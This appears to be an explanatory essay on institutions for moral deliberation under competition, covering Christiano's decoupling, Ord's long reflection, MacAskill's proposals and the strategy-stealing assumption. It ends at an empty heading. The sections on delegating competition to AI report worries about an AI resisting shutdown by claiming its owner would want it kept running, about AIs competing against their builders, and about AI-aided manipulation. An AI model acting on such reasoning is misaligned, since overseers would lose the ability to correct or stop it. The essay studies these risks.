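# Institutions for collective moral deliberation under economic competition

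## The question and its terms

Collective moral deliberation is people's joint effort to settle what they value and how they should live. They do it while competing for money, votes, territory and military strength, and those who fall behind have less say over what happens next. Philosophers, economists and AI researchers disagree about whether any institution can keep deliberation going under this pressure. Some would pause the competition, while others would leave it alone.

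Suppose two countries of equal size both reach the point where machines can do most jobs. People in one country disagree about whether a life without paid work would be good, who should own the machines and what schools would then be for, so they cap automation while they decide how far to take it. The other country has no cap, and its economy grows faster. After some decades it has a larger market, a larger army and more influence over any treaty on the use of machines. The people who waited may have reached an excellent conclusion by then, but they have lost much of their power to act on it. If they foresee this, they will be tempted to lift the cap early, and they will then automate because the other country did, before they have settled their disagreements.

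### Deliberation, competition and insulation

The two main terms, deliberation and competition, come from AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend. In *Decoupling deliberation from competition* (2021), Paul Christiano uses "deliberation" for thinking about what we want, learning about the world, talking with each other, resolving disagreements and finding better ways to do all of these. He uses "competition" for making money, racing to build infrastructure, running political campaigns and advertisements, and fighting wars. In his account, people under competition become the kind who can win a fight, and they delegate to whichever AI is available first and take up the ideologies that spread most easily, while people who deliberate become who they want to be and delegate only when they trust an AI's judgment above their own.

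Broadly, deliberation is thinking, learning and arguing together about what to value and do, with the participants intending to decide by reasons rather than power. Competition is the contest for money, territory, votes, attention or military strength, in which those who fall behind lose influence. The same act can belong to both, and Christiano himself gives persuasion as a hard case. Two people who want to settle a disagreement have to talk, but each then has a motive to filter what he tells the other and to play on the other's fears.

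Insulation is any arrangement that keeps the course and result of deliberation from depending on who is winning the competition. A rough test is whether the deliberation would have gone the same way if the rivals' positions had been reversed. The term concerns institutions and leaves open which values are correct. Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *Liberalism Forever*, make the same distinction between the question of which future would be best and the question of which institutions are most likely to find a good one.

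Insulation has two forms, pausing and decoupling. Pausing means halting some or all competition until deliberation has finished. In the automation example, both countries would sign a treaty that caps automation and keep to it until the argument was over. Christiano calls pausing a tall order, because the parties would have to stop fighting and any economic development that could give one of them an advantage later. Decoupling means letting competition continue while deliberation proceeds separately. People have always been able to do a little of this by competing now and planning to reflect later, though years of competing will have changed them by then. Christiano hopes that AI agents could do the competing for them.

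He treats pausing as the special case of decoupling in which deliberation ends before competition begins. It helps to distinguish the two because a pause needs the consent of every serious rival, while decoupling needs an agent that one can trust to compete on one's behalf. Decoupling also works poorly for some questions. If a country automates to keep pace, it has already done what its citizens meant to decide about, and they can only hope to be able to undo it.

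### Habermas on language, money and power

The worry long predates current AI systems. The German philosopher and social theorist Jürgen Habermas (1929–2026) wrote about it from the 1960s on. One of his early targets was technocracy. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jürgen Habermas* describes this as a style of politics in which leaders treat economic growth, stability and national security as "objective necessities" and ask experts how best to secure them. People then stop debating which kind of growth they want, and why. A minister who tells the first country that it must automate because the second is doing so is treating automation as such a necessity.

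Habermas developed this worry into a full theory in *The Theory of Communicative Action* (1981). In communicative action, people coordinate by reaching an understanding. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jürgen Habermas*, each speaker implicitly claims that what they say is true, sincere and right by shared norms, and commits to giving reasons if a listener rejects any of these claims. In strategic action, people try to influence others to get what they themselves want. A manager who asks her staff whether a night shift is fair, and would drop it if they showed her that it wasn't, is acting communicatively. If she offers a bonus to the first ten who sign up, she is acting strategically.

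Two kinds of social order correspond to the two kinds of action. The lifeworld is the stock of shared background knowledge that lets people understand each other, together with the parts of life, such as the family and civil society, where they mostly coordinate by talking. The system consists chiefly of the economy and the state bureaucracy, where money and administrative power coordinate action. A buyer and a seller, for example, need to agree on little besides the price. Habermas saw great advantages in this, since nobody could run a modern economy by discussion. In *The Tasks of a Critical Theory*, he describes money and power as media that replace language in coordinating action, and he denies that this replacement by itself deforms social relations.

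Habermas argued that money and power do damage when they displace agreement in areas where nothing can substitute for it, such as passing on a culture and its norms. He called this the colonization of the lifeworld. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of privatized housing and health care, where a landlord evicts a tenant who is behind on rent, or a hospital turns away a patient who cannot pay, and neither has moral qualms because each sees only an economic transaction.

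Habermas had already told a history of this sort in his 1962 book on the public sphere, the space outside state, market and family in which private people discuss matters of general concern. He argued that eighteenth-century readers learned to criticize novels, and then governments, in coffee houses and journals. By the mid-twentieth century, corporations, parties and interest groups were managing public opinion through public relations. The members of the early public sphere were almost all educated men with property, and critics have faulted Habermas for paying too little attention to the workers and women it shut out.

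Habermas's account of argument also includes something close to a specification for insulation. Anyone able to speak and act may take part. Participants may question or introduce any assertion and express their attitudes, desires and needs. No coercion, internal or external, may keep a speaker from using these rights. Habermas intended such rules to exclude every force except that of the better argument. They describe an ideal that a real assembly can only approach.

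Some objections to the theory also apply to the terms defined above. The sociologist Hans Joas pointed out that every sphere of life contains many types of action, so colleagues in a firm reason with each other and families bargain. Other critics have added that people who act strategically need not be selfish and can cooperate stably. If these critics are right, most institutions contain both deliberation and competition, and an institution cannot protect deliberation simply by keeping the market out. Another problem is that complaining that money has taken over an area of life that ought to run on mutual understanding requires a moral view about which areas those are, and people disagree about that too.

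Habermas's mechanism is substitution, in which the same people stop settling matters by talking because prices and orders settle them instead. The automation example has a second mechanism, selection, in which people deliberate as well as before but lose influence to people who don't deliberate.

### The arithmetic of falling behind

Selection can be slow and still go very far. Take two groups that start with equal output. The slower one grows at a yearly rate *g* and the faster one at a rate *h*. After *t* years their outputs have multiplied by (1+*g*)^*t* and (1+*h*)^*t*, and dividing the slower group's output by the total gives its share:

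$$\text{share of the slower group} = \frac{1}{1+\left(\frac{1+h}{1+g}\right)^t}$$

If two groups start with equal output and one grows 2 percent a year while the other grows 3 percent, the slower group holds about 27 percent of their combined output after 100 years and under 1 percent after 500. By then its own output has grown roughly 20,000-fold, but if influence follows relative size, it has almost no influence left.

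A temporary delay reduces the slower group's share far less. If the group deliberates for ten years and then matches its rival's growth rate, its share settles at a little under 48 percent. The size of the loss therefore depends heavily on how long deliberation takes and whether the group can return to the faster rate afterward.

The formula and the example are only illustrations. The formula leaves out trade and the copying of technology, and the example holds both growth rates constant for centuries. The example also assumes that the first group grows more slowly because it deliberates, and that a group's share of output equals its share of influence. Later sections test these assumptions. There is already some reason for doubt, since Japan and China both grew much faster than the United States for long stretches of the twentieth century by adopting technologies developed elsewhere.

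### Why AI sharpens the question

Advanced AI could shorten these timescales. Davidson's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021) defines explosive growth as gross world product growing by more than 30 percent a year, and estimates how likely it is by 2100. If one of the two groups grew at 30 percent a year and the other at 2, the slower group's share would fall to about 27 percent after four years instead of a hundred, and below 1 percent after nineteen. A ten-year deliberation would leave it with about 8 percent. In comments on his essay, Christiano wrote that he had imagined people having ten years or more, perhaps a generation, and conceded that this "might just not be realistic".

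The shape of growth matters as well as its speed. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), which its author calls speculative and tentative, starts from the fact that countries growing at the same exponential rate keep their relative sizes. AI that can do both mental and physical work might break this pattern, because a country could then turn output into more labour, and that labour into more output. In the simplest model of this, output follows *Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀/(1 − *kY*₀*t*), where *Y*₀ is the starting output and *k* a constant, and the larger economy grows faster because it is larger. If one country starts at twice the size of another, then by the time it has grown tenfold, the smaller has not yet doubled and the ratio between them is eleven to one. A country that paused briefly and fell a little behind would keep losing ground after the pause ended.

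That model leaves out trade and the copying of technology. With trade, Forethought argues, the trading bloc is the unit that matters, and a single country could leave the rest behind only if it began with more than half of world output. Forethought takes the objection about copying most seriously, and tentatively concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the world, but only through a concerted effort to keep its technology from spreading. It also notes that most economists do not expect AI to speed up growth very much, so the case for urgency rests partly on a disputed forecast. Still, Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, so large shifts between countries do not require growth of 30 percent.

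AI also changes who competes. Christiano imagines people delegating to AI systems that make money, fight wars and keep their owners safe, which would leave the owners free to think. But he also fears that the best way to compete may be to build AI systems that have competing as a goal of their own, and that these systems would end up competing with the people who built them.

The same technology can also be used to persuade people. In a comment on Christiano's essay, Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, gave the example of powerful persuasion tools that everyone uses on everyone else, so that humanity's values come to depend on which tools work best. AI systems may also come to make decisions themselves. In an interview with Forethought, the blogger Matthew Adelstein discussed several political forms this could take, including elected AI representatives, political rights for digital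 minds, and a gradual transfer of control that nobody formally chooses. Such a transfer could happen through many separate decisions to delegate, each of them sensible to someone trying to keep up.

### Five positions

Writers have defended five broad answers. Toby Ord and William MacAskill would postpone irreversible decisions. Ord proposes a "long reflection", a period safe from catastrophe in which humanity works out what is of value. MacAskill, in an essay for Forethought, proposes "viatopia", an intermediate state of society on track for a near-best future. Christiano would have AI systems compete on people's behalf while the people deliberate. Goldstein and Salib would keep markets and democracy and adapt both to new conditions. The economist Robin Hanson, whose 2021 criticism of the long reflection is listed in Aldred (2024), *Long Reflection Reading List*, holds that values need competition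 because a culture's values drift when selection no longer corrects them. Adelstein, writing as Bentham's Bulldog (2026), argues in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* for transferring most high-stakes decisions to AI systems that revise their values through moral reflection, once those systems are aligned, coherent and well tested.

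## The proposal to postpone irreversible decisions

In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord argues that humanity has gained the power to destroy its own future while its wisdom has grown "only falteringly, if at all". Humanity could lose that future through extinction, a permanent collapse of civilization, or a dystopia it cannot escape. In a Future of Life Institute podcast interview about the book, Ord put the chance of such a catastrophe this century at one in six.

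He proposes a strategy in three stages. Humanity would first reach existential security, where the risk of such a catastrophe is low and stays low. It would then undertake the long reflection, and only after that set about achieving its potential. People alive now therefore need not work out what goodness fundamentally is, so long as they avoid the futures that are clearly among the worst.

*What is existential security* reproduces an example from the book that helps explain why security comes first. If the risk of catastrophe stayed at 1 percent a century, humanity would last another hundred centuries on average. If the risk fell by a tenth each century, to 0.9 percent, then 0.81 and so on, humanity would have a better than 90 percent chance of never suffering a catastrophe. By the same arithmetic, humanity would have only a 37 percent chance of completing a 10,000-year reflection if the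 risk stayed at 1 percent a century.

*Reading List Preview* (2022) quotes passages in which Ord says he wants the reflection to settle which future would be best. If moral questions have true answers, he wants the true answer. If not, he wants the answer people would converge on under an ideal process of reflection. If they would not converge, he would accept the best available way to reconcile the remaining views. William MacAskill, who has promoted the idea alongside Ord, has imagined one part of civilization pursuing art and ordinary flourishing while another pursues pure bliss.

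*Reading List Preview*, a personal blog post, raises a concern about who counts as "we" in a long reflection. The participants might conclude that anyone who still disagrees hasn't reflected enough, and lose sympathy for those people. The participants would then be using power to decide for everyone else, even if their reasons were good.

### Past errors and the price of delay

MacAskill argued for waiting in two 2018 interviews, excerpted in MichaelA's *Quotes about the long reflection* (2020). He cited Aristotle, who was brilliant and took ethics very seriously, yet thought slavery was necessary for some people to have good lives. If such a person could be so wrong and so confident, MacAskill reasoned, people today probably hold views that their descendants will find abominable, and they don't know which ones. He therefore proposed that they keep their options open and spend time learning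 more. *Summary of William MacAskill's "Better Futures"* (Brobin, 2026) describes a later essay in which he argues that the best possible future is a very narrow target. If so, even a modest moral error could lose much of the future's value.

This supports waiting only if longer thought tends to correct mistakes, and Ord thinks it does. In a 2026 comment on Wei Dai's essay *The Long (Self-)Correction*, he cited humanity's moral progress over three thousand years, during much of which only a few scattered people were free to think about such things. Change can also come quickly. Ord told the Future of Life Institute that hardly anyone in the 1950s considered the environment an ethical issue, and that within about ten years of Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* nearly every English-speaking country had a cabinet post for it.

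But all this happened amid wars, markets and elections. It is evidence that people can revise their values under competition, but it is little evidence of whether calm would help. Felix Stocker, a critic of the long reflection, suspects that it might not. He points out that Thucydides set out to write for all time but could not have written his history without the pressures of a particular war. The better reason for waiting is that earlier societies had fewer ways to make their errors permanent.

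Lukas Gloor, whom MichaelA also quotes, objects that keeping options open helps least in the worst cases. If careful, altruistic people who are willing to change course end up in control, they will already have avoided most of the bad futures. Gloor worries more about futures in which events pass a point of no return and such people never get control. Ord could agree, since his first stage is to reach safety, but most of the benefit would then depend on that stage.

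The other main argument is that humanity would lose very little by waiting. MacAskill compares the long reflection to the time a person spends thinking before choosing a career. If humanity has a billion years ahead of it, 10,000 years is one part in 100,000 of that time, equivalent to about seven hours of an eighty-year life. Ord considers the objection that galaxies recede beyond humanity's reach during the delay, and puts the relative loss at about one part in five billion a year. At that rate, humanity would lose one part in 50 million of its potential by waiting a century, one part in 500,000 by waiting 10,000 years, and one part in 5,000 by waiting a million years.

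The proposed durations vary enormously. Most of those below come from the EA Forum's encyclopedia entry *Long reflection*, and Ord's latest figure comes from his comments on Dai's essay.

| Proposed by | Year | Length |
|---|---|---|
| MacAskill, in January | 2018 | 10,000 years, or tens of thousands |
| MacAskill, in September | 2018 | Perhaps a million years |
| Dai | 2019 | Thousands or millions of years |
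| Global Priorities Institute, a research centre at Oxford | 2019 | Perhaps tens of thousands of years |
| Ord | 2020 | Centuries or more |
| Ord | 2026 | Ideally thousands of years, with millions as an upper bound |

MacAskill's two figures for the length of the reflection period, given within one year, differ by a factor of a hundred. None of these writers based a length on how long moral disagreements take to settle. Ord calculated his upper bound from the point at which delay starts to sacrifice an appreciable part of the future. The small loss from delay therefore indicates how long humanity could reflect without giving up much of the future, but not how long it would need to reflect.

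The calculation also measures the loss to humanity as a whole, assuming everyone waits together. A party that waits alone can lose almost everything, even when the delay barely harms humanity, as in the earlier example of a ten-year deliberation.

### Viatopia

In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), MacAskill treats the long reflection as one kind of viatopia, or waystation. He thinks people can often recognize a good waystation without knowing their destination, just as travellers lost in the wilderness know to climb to higher ground, where they can see the terrain.

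MacAskill contrasts this proposal with two older approaches. Utopians work out an ideal society and aim for it. MacAskill objects that every generation has had people who were sure what a perfect society looked like, and their descendants found the mistakes obvious. The other approach, which Karl Popper called piecemeal engineering and the futurist Kevin Kelly calls protopianism, is to solve the most urgent problems one by one without a larger plan. MacAskill sees much merit in this approach, but he expects superintelligence, AI far more capable than the best humans in every domain, to bring many huge problems at once, and people would then need some way to decide which to solve first.

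MacAskill borrows from John Rawls to describe a viatopia. Rawls used "primary goods" to mean things that rational people want whatever else they want, such as health and freedom of thought. MacAskill's "societal primary goods" would benefit a society whatever future its members are aiming at. They include material abundance, scientific knowledge and technological capability, the ability to avoid war and other destructive competition, the ability to gain from trade, and a very low risk of catastrophe.

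MacAskill adds what he calls a provisional list of conditions that would help a society steer. The society would keep many different futures possible, and its members would be able and motivated to reflect on their values. They would organize collective deliberation so that better arguments win out over time, and make decisions in ways that help people get what they value. These arrangements would also be stable enough that nobody could easily overturn them.

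A piecemeal reformer would also want most of the primary goods, so the steering conditions are what distinguish the proposal. Two of these conditions conflict, because the arrangements are meant to keep futures open, but making them hard to overturn already locks in part of society's future. MacAskill also gives no weights to the items on his list, so a person who accepts all of them could still answer either way when he asks whether society should speed AI up to cure disease or slow it down to gain wisdom and security.

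The long reflection satisfies the list by pausing the largest choices until people have thought them through. A viatopia could instead let rivals trade and innovate, provided they did not close off too many future options. The two may also differ in timing. MacAskill offers viatopia as a guide through the transition to superintelligence, whereas Ord says he meant the long reflection to come before superintelligence and thinks MacAskill did too. In 2018, however, MacAskill described the long reflection's participants as having "vast intelligence compared to what we have now".

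### A convention on the intelligence explosion

In a January 2026 Forethought note, MacAskill also sketched a much shorter pause. He considers an "intelligence explosion", in which AI speeds up technological development about as much as the agricultural and industrial revolutions did. Governments might then have only months or a few years to decide, for example, how a democracy can survive once machines can do the work of soldiers and police.

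Under the plan, a panel of leading experts would first decide whether the world had crossed a threshold, based on measures of AI capability, AI investment and the wider economy. MacAskill wants the threshold to come before AI poses a serious risk of taking over and before any country becomes far stronger than all the others, but late enough that politicians can see what is approaching and AI can help them deliberate.

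The United States would promise in advance to halt frontier AI development for one month at that point and hold a convention during that month. Any other country could send delegates if it verifiably paused too and refrained from aggression such as stealing AI models. MacAskill is thinking mainly of China and some European states. He expects the United States would probably still make the decisions, and compares this to the founding of the United Nations, whose charter American officials largely wrote.

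The delegates would draft treaties on matters that current law hardly covers. They might restrict AI development, and decide who may have superintelligence and what rights digital minds should have. They would also need rules for new weapons, resources in space and the oceans, and giving people economic power once machines have made their labour obsolete. If a month proved too short, the delegates could extend the convention. They could also delay "particular moments of lock-in", for instance by restricting claims to resources in space, while other development continued.

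One objection MacAskill lists is that the United States, if it is ahead, may see no reason to stop. He replies that a pause would make theft, disruption of its supply chain and pre-emptive attack less likely, and that political leaders may be uneasy about an upheaval that could unseat them. Another objection is that laggards could use the month to steal models, though he expects them to gain more from taking part. In the growth formula used earlier, a country that paused all growth above 2 percent for a month while an equal rival grew at a yearly rate of 30 percent would keep about 49.5 percent of their combined output. The economic loss is trivial, so the danger is that a rival could overturn a military or technical lead in a month. MacAskill's best guess is that the leader will be more than a month ahead, and he concedes that the plan could fail if it is not.

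Enforcement is harder because the League of Nations and the United Nations proved weak, and the United States might soon grow strong enough to ignore whatever it had signed. MacAskill answers that narrower agreements, such as the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals and the Chemical Weapons Convention, have worked better. The United States might choose to keep its word, or the treaties could require countries to develop further AI jointly. Joint development is the more substantial answer because it would change who holds power, but that also gives the leading country the most reason to refuse it.

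He thinks the convention would come too late if AI progress accelerated over days or weeks, and that ordinary politics could cope if the acceleration took many years. He expects something in between, and suggests that countries could agree beforehand on an automatic pause in case things moved faster. One objection is that leaders who see an intelligence explosion coming will act anyway, while those who don't will refuse to pause. He replies that advocates can change how many leaders see it coming. A commenter on the note added that leaders who doubt an explosion will ever happen might concede more, since they expect never to have to keep their commitments.

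MacAskill finds writing substantive rules now the most compelling alternative to the convention. He still prefers the convention because delegates would know more by then and have AI to help them. But he describes the note as work in progress, from a line of research he does not currently plan to pursue.

### Stocker's circularity objection

A month of treaty-making could at most make a longer period of reflection possible. In *Reflecting on the Long Reflection* (2020), Stocker argued that humanity could never reach such a period without first making the decisions that the reflection was supposed to inform. To remove the risk of nuclear war, for example, the world might need a global government or a single power with a monopoly on nuclear weapons, but whether to create either is the sort of question that the long reflection should settle. MacAskill suggested that people might enhance their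 intelligence before reflecting, but whether humans should alter themselves is another such question.

Stocker sees the same circularity in sustaining a long reflection. A reflection of ten thousand years would span about 500 generations, most of whom would give up gains from new technology for people more distant from them than the builders of the pyramids are from us. Longer lives might give them a stake in the outcome, but extending lives that much is also something to reflect on first. Someone could also abandon the reflection to be the first to settle the galaxy. As others come to expect this, they have less reason to wait, and Stocker concludes that selfish parties would all expect the reflection to fail. He thinks only authoritarian institutions could stop them from abandoning it.

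That conclusion is too strong as it stands. Suppose a party gains *W* if the reflection finishes, *F* if it moves first, and *L* if somebody else does, with *W* the largest and *L* the smallest. If it believes with probability *p* that everyone else will wait, waiting is the better choice when

$$p > \frac{F-L}{W-L}$$

Suppose a party values a completed reflection at 100, moving first at 60, and waiting while another party moves at 10. It should wait if it is more than about 56 percent confident that the others will wait too. Mutual waiting can therefore be stable among selfish parties, provided they value a completed reflection above moving first. Such confidence is hard to sustain over a long period. If each of 200 states independently had a 1 in 10,000 chance of acting early in any century, the probability that all of them would keep waiting is 98 percent for one century, but only about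 14 percent for 10,000 years.

Stocker considers whether computers could shorten the reflection. By one estimate, all the thinking humans have ever done amounts to about 10³⁶ computational operations, and a planet-sized computer could perform 10⁴² a second. If computation could answer moral questions, the reflection might take days. He objects that people would first have to build the computer, and could make disastrous choices before they finished it. He also doubts that better thinking would bring agreement, because some good ways of life are incompatible, as those of Athens and Sparta were. Ord's fallback of conciliation partly answers this doubt, but the parties would still need somebody to enforce the bargain.

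Ord answers the circularity charge by proposing to postpone less. In his comments on Dai's essay, he says he would delay only radical technologies and choices, such as superintelligence or humanity's spread through the galaxy, until people can show that the risk is low or unavoidable, or can find a safer version. In the meantime, people would use narrower and safer tools, such as programs that prove theorems. He complains that Robin Hanson attacks a straw man in which all new technology has to wait. MacAskill's suggestion that the convention restrict claims in space has the same aim as Ord's proposal.

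Postponing irreversible decisions works well for settling space, because launching a settlement is visible and can be delayed without first deciding how humanity should live. The proposal also removes any need to enhance human intelligence before reflecting. It is less convincing for nuclear weapons or superintelligence, where somebody must keep rivals from acting. An inspectorate able to find every illicit AI project on Earth for centuries would hold great power, and people would want to reflect before creating it.

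The difficulty comes from Ord's definition of security, which requires lasting safeguards that make it "almost impossible to fail". A safeguard that later governments can repeal may not last, but making it impossible to repeal would lock something in before people have reflected. Ord told the Future of Life Institute that the United States and Russia should renew New START, a nuclear arms treaty that was then due to expire within a year. The expiry date of such a treaty keeps options open, but it also means the treaty cannot protect anyone for 10,000 years. Reversible safeguards could much more plausibly protect a period of reflection lasting decades, or perhaps a century.

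Some commitments also have no single moment at which anyone could delay them. A country may automate, for example, through thousands of separate purchases. To delay this, a government would have to regulate ordinary competition and decide how much growth to give up in the meantime. Ord himself now describes the sequence of removing every trap first and reflecting afterwards as a simplification. Temporary limits on a few dangerous steps are easier to defend against Stocker's criticism, but they still need a rule for when they end.

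### Dai's long self-correction

Dai thinks that more time would not be enough on its own. He objects that the term "long reflection" suggests humans mainly need longer to think. He proposes a "long self-correction" instead, because he believes humans lack the competence to build superintelligence, oversee it, or serve as the model for its values. He argues that they have no workable moral framework and are bad at philosophy and long-range strategy without realizing it. He cites as evidence FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange that failed in 2022, and the early Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organization. He thinks people at both tried to do as much good as possible while taking their own philosophical and strategic competence for granted.

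Dai also lists flaws in people's motives. He describes human morality in practice as a kind of status game in which careful philosophy usually earns little respect. People want power and standing, which one person can gain only if another loses them, yet they rarely mention this when they discuss how to improve the future. They are also easy to manipulate with flattery or plausible philosophical arguments. If he is right, the deliberators would still compete with each other for status even if a treaty halted competition between states.

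Ord replied that he endorses both ideas and sees them as parts of the same thing, although he isn't sure how to give "humans are bad at philosophy" a clear meaning. He and Dai disagree about the order. Dai expects existential security only once the correction is largely complete, because people who overrate their own judgment could lock in a mistake or stop early. Ord would deal with the immediate dangers first. He expects traps to develop slowly enough for people to notice and avoid them, and he would not give the process a formal structure, which might itself trap people. Dai's order makes Stocker's circle harder to break, because people would have to become competent before they were safe, yet they need safety to have time to become competent.

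Dai is hopeful because humans have made progress on these flaws over a very long time, for reasons nobody understands well. He would preserve the conditions in which that happened and give no person or machine the power to end the progress permanently. But one commenter argued that the most urgent flaw is people's inability to coordinate well on a large scale, which Dai mentions only in passing. People would have to coordinate to begin correcting their flaws, so they cannot rely on that process to fix this one.

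## The proposal to let AI systems compete while people deliberate

Postponing irreversible decisions works only if every serious rival agrees to wait. Christiano does not dismiss that goal, but he thinks people will probably need a stopgap in the meantime. He proposes letting AI systems continue the competition while people deliberate.

He illustrates the proposal with two characters, Alice and Bob, who compete for influence and have not yet worked out what they want or settled their disagreements. Each delegates the competition to an aligned AI, one that tries to do what its owner intends. Alice's AI earns money for her, bargains with other AIs, fights if there is a war and keeps her safe. Eventually the AIs are so capable that her own efforts make no difference to the competition, and she can spend her time learning, arguing and deciding what she values. Once she has decided, she tells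 the AI how to use the influence it has kept for her.

Christiano expects explosive growth, and technology close to its limits, within 50 to 100 years, but he does not think people should try to keep pace. Under his proposal, they would accept some benefits, such as less hunger and sickness, and shut out changes they could not understand. They would go on raising children and refining their norms in small steps, as past generations did. Even once they could make themselves much smarter, they would do it slowly. This avoids one of Stocker's circles, since the deliberation can start before anyone decides whether to enhance human intelligence.

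Carlsmith (2025), in *Video and transcript of talk on "Can goodness compete?"*, distinguishes work from the values that direct it. When parents hire a security guard, the guard does the work, but he protects their children because the parents care about them. Carlsmith thinks human labour will be hopelessly uncompetitive once AI is advanced enough, but that human values could still compete if AI systems worked to promote them. He finds this future strange and in many ways problematic.

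### The strategy-stealing assumption

Alice keeps her influence only if her AI does about as well as rivals that have no deliberating owner to look after. *The strategy-stealing assumption* (Christiano, 2019) names this condition after a proof in game theory. The proof applies to some symmetric games in which an extra move can never hurt a player. If the second player had a winning strategy, the first could make any opening move and then use that strategy. Both players would then win, which is impossible, so the second player cannot have a winning strategy.

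The assumption applies this reasoning to the contest for the future. If an AI with alien goals has a plan for gaining influence, people with similar resources and equally capable AI should have a plan that gains them about as much. The influence has to be flexible, like money or secure territory, so that its owners can decide later how to use it. In Carlsmith's example, someone with good values competes against a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips. The two act identically until the end, when the machine builds paperclips and the person builds something worthwhile.

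Suppose two groups start with equal assets, and invested assets grow 25 percent a year. If one group stops investing for 20 years while it deliberates, its rival's assets multiply by 1.25²⁰, or about 87, and the group that stopped is left with about 1 percent of the total. If an AI instead invests the group's assets during those years and earns 24 percent a year, they multiply by about 74, and the group ends with about 46 percent of the total.

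The missing percentage point might be what the group spends on checking its AI's work, or on feeding and protecting people. It reduces the group's share only slightly over 20 years, but the loss compounds, and after a century the group would hold about 31 percent. Physical limits would prevent growth of 25 percent a year from lasting many centuries, and the shares could settle once it ended. A group with a slightly inferior AI could therefore deliberate for a very long time, provided it had not fallen too far behind by then. However, the calculation assumes that influence builds up smoothly, and in a war a group with 46 percent of the assets could lose all of them.

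### When the assumption fails

The assumption is only that an equally good plan exists. It doesn't require that people can watch a rival and copy its moves. A surprise attack by an AI might leave nobody alive to copy it. Alice's AI would have to anticipate the attack or make it impossible, and defending people may be harder than attacking them.

Her AI also has to be as capable as the others. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) gives some early evidence of what happens when it isn't. For a week, the AI company ran a marketplace in which its model Claude bought and sold on behalf of employees in its San Francisco office. ForkLog's *Anthropic tests an AI agent marketplace* reports that 69 people took part, each with a budget of $100. Claude first interviewed them about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how they wanted their agent to negotiate. The agents then posted listings,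 haggled and closed deals.

According to VPNCentral's *Claude AI Agents Closed 186 Deals in Anthropic Marketplace Experiment*, the deals totaled a little over $4,000, or about $22 each. Some agents ran on Opus, a stronger version of Claude, and others on the weaker Haiku. On average, sellers with Opus earned $2.68 more per item and buyers with Opus paid $2.45 less, and each difference was more than a tenth of the average price. The people with weaker agents did not clearly notice that they were doing worse. The participants were colleagues trading personal belongings, and the experiment did not test whether an agent could protect its owner from a determined enemy. But if the same thing happened on a larger scale, Alice could lose much of her influence while she deliberated, without noticing.

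The AI may also not know what Alice wants. Suppose another group offers it a valuable alliance on the condition that digital minds get the vote. Alice hasn't decided whether they should, and the offer expires tomorrow. One commenter on Christiano's essay argued that competition keeps producing unfamiliar choices like this, because rivals look for moves their opponents haven't considered. People would then have to deliberate about each choice at the speed of the competition, which the proposal was meant to prevent.

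Christiano takes an owner's preferences to be what she would prefer on reflection, so Alice does not have to approve each move. She can ask her AI to acquire flexible influence and make sure she stays in control of it, and the AI would judge the details by that standard. Dai objected that such an AI might conclude that Alice would, on reflection, want it to keep running, and then resist when she tried to switch it off. Christiano replied that being open to correction is only one of the things an owner wants from an AI, and that the AI should go by what "control" and "shutting down" would mean to her on reflection, not by her judgment at that moment. That asks a lot of a system whose owner is still working out what she values. If Alice would rather have an AI that always obeys the off switch, she may have to accept one that competes less well.

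Owners can also fail to use the opportunity. Christiano worries that people might hand their resources to an unaligned AI because it seems like a good idea at the time. He also acknowledges that AI systems that care more about the distant future than most people do could gain a one-time advantage in influencing it. Dai replies that even a one-time advantage could cause humanity to lose much of the future's value.

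Carlsmith is most concerned about the problems that would remain even if the AIs were aligned and equally capable. He distinguishes two kinds of harmful competition. In an ordinary arms race, both sides would prefer smaller arsenals, so both gain from an agreement if they can trust each other to keep it. In the second kind, a rival wants growth for its own sake. Carlsmith calls such rivals "locusts", a name he came to regret. On reaching a new galaxy, they might burn most of it to reach the next one 1 percent faster. Someone who wanted to use the galaxy for anything, even making paperclips, would not copy them. Bargaining with locusts to slow down would also fail, because they have no other use for the resources they would save.

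Less exotic values can also be a handicap. A group that refuses to lie, or to run its economy on suffering, gives up strategies that a less scrupulous rival can use. A group that cares about biological humans has to defend fragile bodies. Carlsmith also suggests that less reflective agents may have an advantage, even when they are making mistakes by their own standards, because they don't stop to ask whether they should act as they do. This matters for decoupling because the people who want time to deliberate are the ones likely to have second thoughts about what their AIs are doing for them.

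None of this proves that good values lose. Carlsmith says that competitiveness depends on the environment, since a shark beats a gorilla in water and loses to it on land. One commenter on the talk put the chance that defence beats attack in space at about 80 percent, and estimated that leaving locusts unchecked would lose only about a fifth of the future's value. Carlsmith thinks the best futures would need limits on competition, at least to keep locusts from arising or growing powerful. The amount of control this would take frightens him, because it could end in tyranny or stagnation. Decoupling was meant to let people deliberate without controlling their rivals, so the more often good values are a competitive handicap, the less it can replace a pause.

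### Persuasion between the deliberators

Christiano acknowledges several difficulties with his proposal, and persuasion worries him most. Alice and Bob cannot settle their disagreements without talking, and talking gives each a chance to manipulate the other. Alignment does not solve this, because an AI that does what Bob intends will help him manipulate Alice if he intends to. That help becomes more useful to him as AI becomes more persuasive.

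The threat of manipulation also brings back the competitive pressure on people that delegating to AIs was supposed to remove. If Bob becomes smarter faster than Alice, he may be able to talk her into almost anything. She then has a reason to modify her own mind faster than she would like, or to delegate to an AI she doesn't trust.

Christiano suggests that two parties could deliberate separately, perhaps for a very long time, and meet again when they are ready. This would protect them from each other, but they would stop learning from each other. They might also be unable to trust each other afterwards, because either could have turned hostile in the meantime. To address this, he considers letting each inspect the other's history, or creating new communities for both to join, whose origins everyone could trust.

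The alternative is to agree on rules against manipulation and against racing ahead, either across a whole society or within smaller communities. Christiano thinks people may want such rules early, before anyone can use manipulation or a head start to gain power. People would first have to define manipulation, and Dai remarked that almost nobody was working on this. Small communities could rely on mutual trust, but another commenter pointed out that they might be unable to share what they had learned with outsiders who suspected a trick. Christiano expects this to be messy and doubts that anyone can fully separate deliberation from competition.

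### Agreement before anyone has won

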